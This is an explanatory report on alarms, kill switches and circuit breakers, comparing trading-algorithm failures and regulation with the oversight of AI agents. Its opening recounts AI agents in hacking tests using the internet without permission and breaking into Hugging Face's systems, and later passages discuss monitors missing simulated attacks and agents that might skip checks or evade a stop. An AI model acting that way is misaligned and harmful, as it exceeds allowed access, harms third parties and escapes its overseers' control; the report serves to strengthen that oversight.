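An alarm leaves the agent running, and someone has to decide whether to interrupt it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

An earlier sign came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In early July the security team dealt with a related fault, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not appreciate what the other team had seen in May. Within about a week, the agents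 began their intrusion into Hugging Face.

An alert on 19 July finally led to a full investigation. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI made the connection the next day. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have prompted it to respond sooner.

OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running during these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though a monitor will usually perform well on an incident its developers have already studied.

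### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, its monitoring software pages researchers and security engineers when it detects the most severe kinds of behaviour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the software has up to 30 minutes after detection to send the alert, so as much as an hour could pass before the activity is paused.

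On 27 June staff asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping a test, and they could answer no while knowing that the activity was real. The new rule would have required them to show that nothing was wrong. They could not have shown that, so they would have had to pause the test about two weeks before the break-in. This assumes that the software would have graded the June alert as one of the most severe, which is far from certain.

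A pause that begins unless someone objects wastes a lot of time if false alarms are common. Anthropic's checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At 1,000 actions an hour, the same error rate would produce four false alarms an hour, which would occupy two people full time if each alarm took 30 minutes to investigate. OpenAI has reason to reserve the rule for severe alerts, but the rule then depends on alerts being graded correctly. Monitoring also takes computing power. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, an increase that a competitor could avoid by not monitoring.

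A 30-minute deadline suits an intrusion that develops over days, but it would be far too long for most agents that handle money. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a deadline of that length would have cost it roughly $300 million. Citigroup's trader cancelled the basket in less than 15 minutes.

A company can work out how long it has to stop a malfunctioning agent by dividing the loss it can bear by the fastest rate of loss its limits allow. Suppose an agent can make at most ten payments a minute, each of up to 200 euros, so it can lose 2,000 euros a minute. If the company can bear a loss of 20,000 euros, it has ten minutes to detect the problem and stop the agent. If the software takes four minutes to detect the problem, the person on duty has six minutes to respond. If the total is only a few seconds, only a check before the agent acts is quick enough.

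### A recipient, a deadline and a default

The cases differ in who received the alarm, how long that person had and what happened if nobody did anything.

| Alarm | Recipient | Deadline | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's 97 e-mails, 2012 | A group of staff with no duty to respond | None | The router kept running |
| Citigroup's 284 alerts, 2022 | A desk covering for another team | None | Trading continued |
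| Citigroup's 242 suspensions, 2022 | The same desk | None needed | The orders stayed suspended |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 | On-call staff | None reported | The test continued |
| OpenAI's rule since August 2026 | Paged researchers and engineers | 30 minutes | Uncertain |

Citigroup's suspensions are the only alarms in the table that certainly worked without a quick response, because the software had already stopped the orders when it raised the alarms. A good recipient and a short deadline make a response more likely, but the default probably matters most because it alone protects a company when no one responds.

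OpenAI's rule is weaker than it first appears because OpenAI expects responders to carry out the pause. If nobody answers the page, it isn't clear that the pause would happen. The company says its end goal is to shut down severe cases automatically. A deployer with a simpler agent could automate the pause from the start by having software hold the agent's next actions when the deadline passes, unless someone has recorded a reason to continue.

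The alarm should go to one named person on each shift who has the authority to stop the agent without asking the team that runs it. If it goes to a shared inbox, each reader can assume that someone else will deal with it. The alarm should also require an acknowledgement. Citigroup's second team waited four hours before following up its e-mail. In the example with six minutes to spare, the software could call a deputy if the first person has not responded after two minutes.

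An alarm should describe the whole problem. Citigroup's covering desk received 284 separate alerts, each about one large order, when the useful message was that one trader was selling $189 billion of shares. For a payment agent, "500 payments to the same supplier in three minutes" is a better alarm than 500 payment notices, because it gives the person on duty a good chance of making the right decision before the deadline.

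## How a kill switch works and where the law requires one

Once the person on duty decides that an alarm is real, they need a way to stop the agent. Trading firms use a kill switch, which starts a sequence of steps. A firm that takes these steps in the wrong order can make the problem worse.

### Stopping a trading algorithm

The firm first blocks new orders, using software between the algorithm and the market. If it cancelled the existing orders first, the algorithm might immediately replace them.

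Next, it cancels the orders still waiting at the trading venue. A cancellation is a message to the venue, so some orders will trade before it arrives. The firm also has to know which orders to cancel. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible. A firm that can't do this has to cancel all its orders, including those from systems that work properly.

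The firm should cut the connection only after its orders are cancelled. If it disconnects earlier, it can no longer send cancellations, and other traders can still trade with the orders it left behind. Some venues offer a "cancel on disconnect" command, which removes a member's orders when its connection drops. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the rulebook for trading venues known as RTS 7, includes this command in the tests that members must pass before they connect.

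The last step is to deal with the positions left open, because a kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. Suppose a firm wants 100,000 shares, has bought 30,000 and has an order for 5,000 waiting. The switch cancels the order for 5,000 and prevents orders for the other 65,000, but the firm still owns 30,000 shares and someone must decide whether to keep them. Knight Capital had to get rid of its unwanted positions after it stopped trading.

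According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm with several trading systems can combine switches and written procedures instead of connecting every system to one button, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Some products called kill switches are tools for self-restraint. *Introducing Kill Switch*, from the Indian broker Zerodha, describes a feature that lets customers disable their own trading for at least 12 hours, for example after a run of losses. They have to close all their positions and cancel all orders before they can use it, so it would be useless against a runaway algorithm.

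### Stopping an agent

An agent's work may be spread over more systems than a trading algorithm's. To stop an agent that pays suppliers, a company could take these steps:

1. Refuse all further tool calls, using software outside the agent.
2. End the agent's session and the sessions of any other agents it started.
3. Revoke its credentials at the bank and every other system that accepts them.
4. Cancel the jobs it has queued, such as payments awaiting release and scheduled e-mails.
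5. Freeze the affected accounts until someone has worked out what happened.

A payment that the agent queued this afternoon will still leave the bank tomorrow if the company stops after the second step, which is easy to do because the agent then appears to be off. Any other agent that it started may also have its own session and keys, so the company needs a record of which agent started which, much as a trading firm needs to know where each order came from.

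Revoking a key may not work immediately either, because some systems check permissions only at start-up. The company also needs a second key, which the agent doesn't hold, to cancel the queued payments. Without one, the company can't cancel them after revoking the agent's key, just as a trading firm that disconnects too early can't cancel its open orders.

A stop can apply at several levels:

| What stops | In trading | For an agent |
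|---|---|---|
| One action | One order | One request, such as a single payment |
| One job | One parent order and its child orders | One session and any agents it started |
| One system | Every order from one algorithm | Every session of one agent, and its credentials |
| One group | Every order from one desk or client | Every agent in one department |
| Everything | All the firm's orders at all venues | Every agent on the company's account |

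Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that covers most of these levels. An operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but Axios reports no test of that claim.

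There are also proposals to stop AI systems through their hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation. Such chips might help a government stop a dangerous model, but they wouldn't help a company stop its invoice agent, because the agent runs on chips that thousands of other customers also use.

A narrow stop does less harm, so staff will probably use it sooner. But it works only if they know which part is at fault. Knight Capital's staff guessed wrong and made the problem worse. When the cause is unclear, it is safer to stop everything and then restart the parts that prove sound.

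### Detection, decision and execution

The time it takes to stop a system is the time for someone or something to detect the problem, plus the time for someone to decide to stop the system, plus the time for the stop to take effect.

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10 million a minute. The exchange called at about 9:35, five minutes after trading opened. If the loss grew evenly, stopping then would have limited it to roughly $51 million. The other $409 million or so accumulated over the next 40 minutes, while staff knew something was wrong but were still looking for the cause.

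The loss probably did not grow evenly, though. Only one server was faulty at first, and the other seven became faulty after staff removed the new code. Prices also tend to move against a firm as its position grows. If Knight's positions had grown at a constant rate and each extra share had moved the price by the same amount, the loss would have grown with the square of the time. Stopping after a ninth of the time would then have limited the loss to $5.7 million, one eighty-first of the total.

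Some facts suggest a higher cost for the first five minutes. The gap between buying and selling prices is usually widest just after the market opens, which makes the first trades expensive. Part of Knight's loss also came from selling its positions at a discount afterwards, and it would have had to sell some even after a quick stop. The cost of those five minutes was still probably below $51 million, but nobody can say by how much without a minute-by-minute record.

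At Citigroup in 2022, most of the delay came from detection, because nobody acted on the alerts. The firm also needed a cancel button that worked the first time. Knight, by contrast, needed a rule about when to disconnect.

RTS 6, a European Commission regulation, sets a strict standard for two of the three delays. It requires alerts within five seconds of the triggering event, and firms must be able to cancel their orders "immediately". It requires only a process for acting "as soon as possible" for the decision between the alert and the cancellation. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay would have cost about $850,000, while the 40 minutes after the exchange's call cost hundreds of millions.

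A company therefore has to set its own time limit for deciding whether to stop an agent, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule. If the agent handles money, the company could tell staff to stop it whenever they can't explain an alarm within one minute. Staff then don't have to judge when to stop it while they are tempted to keep looking for the cause.

A kill switch can also trigger automatically. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), from India's securities regulator, SEBI, defines a kill switch as an emergency function that should automatically halt trading when "pre-defined conditions" are met. An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt good work, so it suits situations where losses grow faster than a person can respond.

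A kill switch doesn't help if the failure goes undetected. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, and its report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, so the figures may not describe its current monitoring. A company should still assume that some failures will go unnoticed for a long time, and keep the limits on what the agent can do.

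### What a sudden stop can break

A kill switch can cause losses if it stops an algorithm partway through a set of trades. For example, a firm may buy £10 million of shares and plan to sell futures contracts a moment later to protect itself against a fall in the market. If someone presses the kill switch between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without that protection, and a 2% fall costs it £200,000, even if the algorithm would have completed the second trade correctly. If the firm is also a market maker, its sudden withdrawal leaves other investors with fewer prices to trade at. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and ESMA suggests gradual procedures for the same reason.

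An agent stopped partway through a task can also leave a transaction half finished. Suppose a travel agent's AI is moving a passenger to a later flight, and the company stops it after it cancels the old ticket but before it buys the new one. The passenger now has no flight and may not find out until they reach the airport.

When an agent that makes payments is stopped, the danger is that the records won't match what it did. If the agent sends a payment and stops before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again after a restart. Recording the payment first avoids this, but then a badly timed stop can leave an invoice marked as paid when no money has left the bank. That mistake is easier to correct, because an unpaid supplier will complain, while one paid twice may not.

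Switching off an agent may harm people who rely on its work. For example, one company's AI in Utah renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. If the company switched it off on a Friday evening and no doctor took over, some patients could run out of medicine over the weekend. Stopping the AI would still be right if it were approving dangerous doses, but the company would need doctors ready to take over.

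These harms also delay the stop. If staff know that pressing the switch will strand passengers, they will want to be sure before they press it. A good fallback makes it easier to stop early.

### What a safe fallback needs

The company can reduce the harm from a stop by changing the order of the agent's steps. If the travel agent's AI buys the new ticket before it cancels the old one, a stop between the two steps leaves the passenger with two tickets, which costs money but doesn't cause a missed flight. For each kind of task, the company should work out what a stop at each step would leave behind and choose the order that does the least harm.

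For some tasks, no order of steps makes it safe to stop partway, so the company has to decide beforehand whether a stop should let the current step finish, undo it or hold it for a person. Letting the step finish is reasonable for a hedge that takes another second, but not if the agent is deleting files. The software needs a log of completed steps, kept where the agent can't change it. Without one, the people who take over have to reconstruct the work from bank statements and e-mails, as the founder of PocketOS did for customers.

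The company also needs enough people to take over the agents' work. If the agents take 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs three minutes for each, replacing them would take 50 people, which is more than companies keep in reserve. But if only one action in 20 is too urgent to wait until the next day, three people can keep up, provided the company has already sorted its tasks by urgency. They also need their own logins and recent practice, since someone who hasn't paid an invoice by hand for two years will be slow.

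RTS 6 requires trading firms to have most of this in writing. Their plans must include a policy for using the kill switch, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, staff training and another way to manage outstanding orders and positions. RTS 7 requires trading venues to be able to resume trading "within or close to two hours" of a disruption. A company can set a similar recovery time for each of its agents by asking how long customers could manage without that agent.

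Restarting the agent needs rules as well. The person who restarts it should know why it failed and should not have targets that depend on a quick restart. They should also clear the backlog first, or the agent may send every delayed payment at once, including the duplicates that caused the stop.

### Five legal duties compared

European trading firms have the most explicit duty. The table compares it with four other sets of rules.

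| Rule | Who must be able to stop the system | What must stop | Are drills required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 12 | The trading firm | Any or all unfilled orders at any or all venues | Yearly tests cover the switch |
| RTS 7, Article 18 | The trading venue | A member's access and its unfilled orders | No drill specifically for the switch |
| Market Access Rule | The broker, though the rule names no kill switch | New orders that would break a limit | No, but a yearly review |
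| India's rules for retail algorithms | The exchange | Orders from one algorithm | None in the regulator's circular |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee a high-risk AI system | The system, which must halt in a safe state | None in the article |

Article 12 of RTS 6 doesn't mention blocking new orders, so a firm could satisfy it by cancelling every order even if its algorithm kept sending new ones. Article 14 closes this gap by requiring the firm to be able to shut the algorithm down. RTS 6 doesn't specify which employee must control the kill switch, but it requires compliance staff either to have direct access to it or to be able "at all times" to reach someone who does. At a company with an AI agent, this would mean that someone outside the team that runs the agent can stop it, including at night.

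Firms must include the kill switch in their yearly stress test and test their continuity plans every year, but neither duty explicitly requires staff to do timed drills with the switch. A deployer should run these drills anyway, by starting a harmless fault on a test copy without warning staff and timing the detection, the decision and the stop separately. The drill should include queued jobs and agents that the first agent started, since these are the easiest to miss.

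Under RTS 7, a trading venue can act when a member firm can't. If a member's own system can't delete its orders, the member can ask the venue to do it. The venue must also be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative, or when asked by a regulator or by the clearing member, the firm that guarantees the member's trades. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that ESMA has proposed recasting RTS 7, with a focus on circuit breakers, so the wording of these duties may change. Companies that use AI agents have few equivalents of the venue. No one can recall a thousand e-mails after an agent sends them, but a bank can freeze an account, so it is worth having its emergency number before anything goes wrong.

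The Market Access Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), doesn't mention a kill switch. A broker can block all of a customer's new orders by lowering the customer's credit limit to zero, but the rule doesn't require it to cancel orders already waiting at an exchange. The broker must review the overall effectiveness of its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule, but neither duty requires a shutdown drill. The American derivatives regulator proposed a rule that would have required kill switches, then abandoned it.

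India's rules require the exchange to give each registered algorithm an ID and brokers to attach that ID to every order. The exchange must be able to use a kill switch on the orders from any one ID. SEBI (2025) postponed the rules several times, and they have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. BSE (2026), one of India's main exchanges, says its risk system also lets brokers cancel or stop the orders of one algorithm. A deployer could copy this approach by attaching each agent's identity to every payment and e-mail it sends.

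Outlook Money's *Sebi to Issue AI/ML Guidelines for Capital Markets* reports that SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in August that the regulator's coming AI guidelines would require kill switches. IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) reports that in mid-November he was still saying the guidelines would come "soon".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the five written for AI. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk and requires that their human overseers be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must halt in a safe state, but the article doesn't define that term, so whoever designs the system has to decide what counts as safe. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading with AI does not currently count as high-risk, and an agent that pays ordinary supplier invoices probably doesn't either. A European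 firm must have a kill switch for an algorithm that buys shares, but it may have no legal duty to have one for an agent that makes payments from its bank account.

### Stopping an agent without the supplier's help

Many trading firms use algorithms that another company built or runs. In non-binding guidance, ESMA expects their contracts to give them the "unconditional capacity" to monitor, suspend or end this trading without depending on the supplier's "consent or intervention". Even when a contract removes the need for consent, the firm still has to wait for the supplier to intervene if only the supplier's engineers can reach the switch.

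Regulators elsewhere have addressed the same dependence. In India, the National Stock Exchange (NSE, 2025) requires outside providers' algorithms to run on the broker's own servers, so that the broker keeps control of the risk. American brokers may use another company's risk controls, but according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), they must be able to adjust those controls in real time and may not simply accept the supplier's assurance that they work.

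By this standard, a company's contract with an AI provider should let it suspend an agent at any time, without giving notice or a reason and without penalty. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the company can't see whether it has stopped, so the contract should also say how quickly the provider will end the session, whether that includes scheduled jobs and other agents, and how the provider will confirm that they have stopped. The company also needs access to the logs so it can work out what the agent did. It needs notice of any change to the stop function because it should then test the switch again.

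The provider may also stop the service because of an outage or a safety problem with the model. For trading venues that outsource their systems, RTS 7 requires the contract to set out what the supplier will do if it can't provide the service, including bringing in a substitute. The venue must also be able to end the contract without harming its clients. A company that depends on one model should know whether another can replace it, and should have tested the replacement too.

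A small company has little chance of negotiating such terms with a large AI provider, but it can get most of the protection by controlling the means of stopping the agent. The company should run the software that checks each action on its own systems and issue the agent's credentials itself. If the provider doesn't respond, the company can still refuse the agent's requests and revoke the agent's bank credentials. The agent may keep running on the provider's servers, but it can no longer make payments.

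## Whether mandatory kill switches work

European trading firms have had to keep a kill switch since January 2018, when RTS 6 took effect. Companies considering kill switches for their AI agents, and governments considering requiring them, would want to know whether the rule has reduced losses.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be that firms suffer fewer or smaller losses where the law requires a switch than where it doesn't. Comparing Europe with the United States wouldn't isolate the effect of that requirement. The American Market Access Rule doesn't mention kill switches, but many American firms presumably have them anyway. Europe's RTS 6 also requires price collars, stress tests and much else, so any difference in losses could be due to those requirements.

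Large failures are also too rare for a comparison between firms to show whether kill switches work. Suppose one in 1,000 trading firms without a kill switch has a disastrous malfunction each year, and a switch would turn half of these disasters into minor incidents. Over ten years, 500 firms without a switch would have about five disasters and 500 firms with a switch would have two or three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

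It would be easier to measure how long malfunctions last. Small malfunctions are much more common than disasters, and exchanges time-stamp every order, so a regulator could check whether the time between a firm's first and last faulty orders fell after a rule took effect. But the regulator would need firms to report their small malfunctions, which seldom become public. A firm that stops a faulty algorithm after 20 seconds and loses $50,000 may have no duty to announce it, and doing so would make its clients wonder what else might be wrong.

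Small failures tend to become public only when larger ones do. British regulators described Citigroup's $2.7 million loss of 2018 when they fined the firm for its far larger mistake of 2022, and the SEC described Knight Capital's $7.5 million loss in its order about the firm's $460 million loss. The public cases are therefore mostly those in which the stop failed or came late. Taken alone, they make kill switches look less effective than they are.

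Circuit breakers are easier to study than kill switches, because the exchange announces every halt and economists can compare prices before and after it. Their research measures what happens when somebody suddenly stops automated trading, but it can't settle whether kill switches work.

### A five-second pause in the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, investigated this "Flash Crash" together. Their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* begins its account with one large order, placed when investors were already nervous.

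An asset manager wanted to sell about $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, in the form of 75,000 contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. As the price fell, fast trading firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

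At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the algorithm kept selling for several more minutes.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said its automatic controls had "operated as designed". It also played down the sell order, noting that it made up 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was selling. The second figure doesn't show that the order was harmless, because the algorithm was programmed to stay near 9% however much its selling disturbed the market.

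The pause probably helped, since prices had been falling faster and faster and turned almost as soon as it ended, though a single case can't rule out that buyers were about to return anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators agreed that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. The pause covered only the futures. Many shares kept falling after it, and a few, such as Boston Beer's, traded at a cent.

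A kill switch at the asset manager might have stopped the selling much earlier, but only if someone had pressed it. The algorithm was doing what its user had asked, so nothing at the firm would have looked like a malfunction. A price limit would have been more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a mistake. An AI agent told to clear a backlog of refunds as fast as possible could do similar damage without breaking any instruction.

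### The blocks that Goldman Sachs lifted

Automatic stops triggered at Goldman Sachs on 20 August 2013, but the bank's staff removed them. Goldman's software checked customers' orders for options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price) against trades the bank might want to make. These trades were supposed to stay inside the software until a customer's order matched one. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error had turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

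The blocks shut off outgoing options orders once the rate of messages passed a set level. An employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored Goldman's trading systems, lifted several by hand. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee believed he had the authority and that no one objected. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015), Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without telling Mission Control, and the employee did not get the options traders' authorisation.

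Goldman noticed the fault before the market opened. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* reports that the bank stopped creating the orders and began cancelling those it had already sent. But staff kept lifting blocks until two minutes after the open, apparently while others at the bank were trying to stop the orders. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded, covering 150 million shares.

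Goldman could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled many trades or adjusted their prices. This came at the expense of the traders on the other side. Goldman was lucky in the kind of mistake it made, because an order at $1 is often obviously wrong. Most of Knight's trades stood because their prices were close to the market's.

The Market Access Rule had applied for about two years by then, and Goldman had several of the controls it called for, but most were poor. The SEC found that the bank's price checks before the market opened were unreasonably wide, and that its tighter regular-hours checks would have stopped thousands of the orders. Staff responsible for the message blocks did not fully understand the policy on lifting them. In a failure unrelated to the incident, Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes, left out several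 business units for months, and had no automatic way to shut off orders when it passed its limit. It paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

ESMA's remedy for this kind of failure is to stop the trading desk from lifting hard blocks. Goldman's case suggests that this isn't enough, since the employee who lifted them worked in a monitoring unit. That employee also needed to know that the system had changed the day before, and needed a rule to keep the blocks in place until someone had explained the burst of orders. A company that lets its security team restart a stopped agent should likewise require someone to explain the behavior that led to the stop before the agent is restarted.

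### China's four days with a circuit breaker

On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market, after a crash in which the CSI 300 share index lost 45% in three months. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

The rule lasted four trading days. On Monday 4 January, the index was down 5% by 1:12 p.m., and trading paused. About six minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% and the market closed. On Thursday, the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from Friday.

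Many people blamed the circuit breaker because they suspected a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being locked in rush to sell as the market nears the trigger, making a halt more likely. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second data on Chinese index futures. They examined whether the market behaved differently as the index approached the trigger, and compared the four days with a period just before the rule took effect, when the index had also moved far enough to have caused a halt.

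Sudden price jumps became significantly more likely as prices neared the level that triggers a trading halt. In the comparison period, distance to the same level made no significant difference. Ordinary volatility stayed about the same near the trigger, and prices were no more likely to fall from one moment to the next. Demand for immediate trades rose as a halt approached, while the supply of offers to trade did not, which would explain the jumps.

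The comparison makes this much stronger evidence than the timing alone, though it still relies on two bad days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* similarly finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

The thresholds were probably part of the problem. The threshold for a short pause was only two percentage points from the one for halting trading for the rest of the day, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. In the United States, the gap is 13 points.

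### American halts in 2015 and 2020

The American circuit breaker stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Exchanges introduced the first version in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Vereckey writes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the breaker stopped the market only once before 2020. The pandemic then set it off four times in ten days.

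| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Down 5.2% |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times and closing figures. On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had been at the halt. The halts are meant to give people time to think, not to reverse a fall, so a lower close doesn't mean a halt failed. The index never reached the 13% trigger.

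The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes became steadier soon after trading resumed, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. But the group consisted of exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, advised by large trading firms, so the people who ran the mechanism were judging it. Comparing volatility before and after a halt also can't show whether the market would have calmed without one.

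*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses this weakness with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. It found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. But they also increased trading, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the study concludes that they helped stabilise the market. Hui Chen, an economist quoted by Vereckey, is more doubtful. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

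The Working Group's report also describes problems in carrying out the halts. CME learned of them on a conference call and halted its futures by hand. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began. These problems remained even though the industry tests the mechanism four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test had also revealed that exchanges planned to reopen in different ways after a full-day halt, and they agreed on one procedure in March 2020. A company that uses one kill switch for several kinds of agent will probably have similar problems.

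The halts of 24 August 2015 were different because they stopped trading in individual securities. The American limit-up/limit-down rule pauses trading in a security for five minutes if it can't trade within a band around its recent price. That morning the rule caused 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many were in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's and get their value from the securities the funds hold.

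Traders normally price an exchange-traded fund by adding up the value of its holdings. But at the open, other safeguards kept nearly half of the securities these funds held from trading on the New York Stock Exchange. Without those prices, 19% of the funds fell by 20% or more. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes SEC chair Mary Jo White as saying that some traded well below the value of their holdings. Each safeguard had a sensible purpose, but the delays in trading the holdings made the funds hard to price.

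Stopping one agent could cause errors in others that depend on it. If a company stops the agent that updates its stock records, the agent that takes orders may go on selling goods that have run out. Before it installs a kill switch on one agent, the company should list the other agents that use that agent's output and decide which of them must stop too.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

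Economists disagree about the magnet effect outside China. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a halt that forces investors to keep shares they can't sell while news is still arriving. Some investors therefore sell before the halt, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. The paper also examines trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a trigger, trading increased, further sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose, most quickly when the trigger was very close.

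This fits their model, but a market that has fallen 6% is usually reacting to alarming news, so some of the extra volatility would presumably have occurred without a circuit breaker. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges found the opposite in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The federation's members operate circuit breakers, so it had an interest in the result.

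The largest sample also does not support the magnet effect. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short pauses on two major European venues and found that trading slowed as a pause approached.

| Study | What stopped | Did traders rush? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The whole US market, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Yes, increasingly as the trigger approached |
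| WFE | The whole US market, in March 2020 | No, they tended to hold back |
| Jian and colleagues | The whole Chinese market, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Yes, in sudden jumps only |
| Clapham | Trading on two European venues, briefly | No |

The length of the stop may explain part of the disagreement. A trader who expects a pause of a few minutes loses little by waiting, while one who expects the market to close for the rest of the day may rush to get out. This would explain both Clapham's result and China's, but not the conflict between the two American studies.

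Stops can also interact with each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceilings' pull on prices grew sixfold when the index came within 3% of the level that triggers a market-wide trading halt.

Vereckey reports two recommendations that Chen draws from the research. Regulators should set the threshold according to how much prices normally move, because a tight threshold in a volatile market will trigger on ordinary news. They should also look for direct signs of disorder, not just price changes. Both recommendations apply to an automatic stop on an agent. If a shop's refunds double every January, a switch that triggers at double the average will shut the agent down each year during its busiest month.

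### Stopping everyone and stopping one firm

These findings don't transfer directly to kill switches. A circuit breaker responds to price moves, whether they come from an error or bad news, and it stops thousands of traders who have done nothing wrong. Those traders know the threshold in advance and can rush to trade before the market reaches it. A kill switch stops one firm, usually without warning to anyone else, so other traders have no reason to rush and can keep trading afterwards.

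A faulty conventional algorithm won't speed up as a stop approaches, since it just repeats its instructions. The magnet effect is therefore a poor argument against requiring kill switches in trading, but it might be a better argument against requiring them for AI agents. An agent told that its session will end when it has used 90% of its budget could try to finish its task before then, perhaps by skipping checks. This is speculation, but a deployer can easily reduce the risk by not showing the agent how close it is to a stop.

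Trading pauses and kill switches also protect different people. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's pause gave other traders time to return but left the seller free to continue. A kill switch would have stopped the seller but not the panic among other traders. A market with only kill switches depends on each firm to notice its own mistakes, which everyone else may notice first.

### What supervisors found in 2024

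Supervisors can see inside firms, so their reviews partly make up for the missing public record. After the Nordic flash crash of 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined investment firms' pre-trade controls during 2024. Most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but how firms set up and governed them was "often divergent and not always robust".

RTS 6 had applied for six years by the time of the review. The review suggests that a legal duty gets most firms to install a control but doesn't ensure that they install it well, which is roughly what the SEC found at Goldman. ESMA's published summary doesn't include the number of firms with weak controls or an estimate of the losses that the controls prevented.

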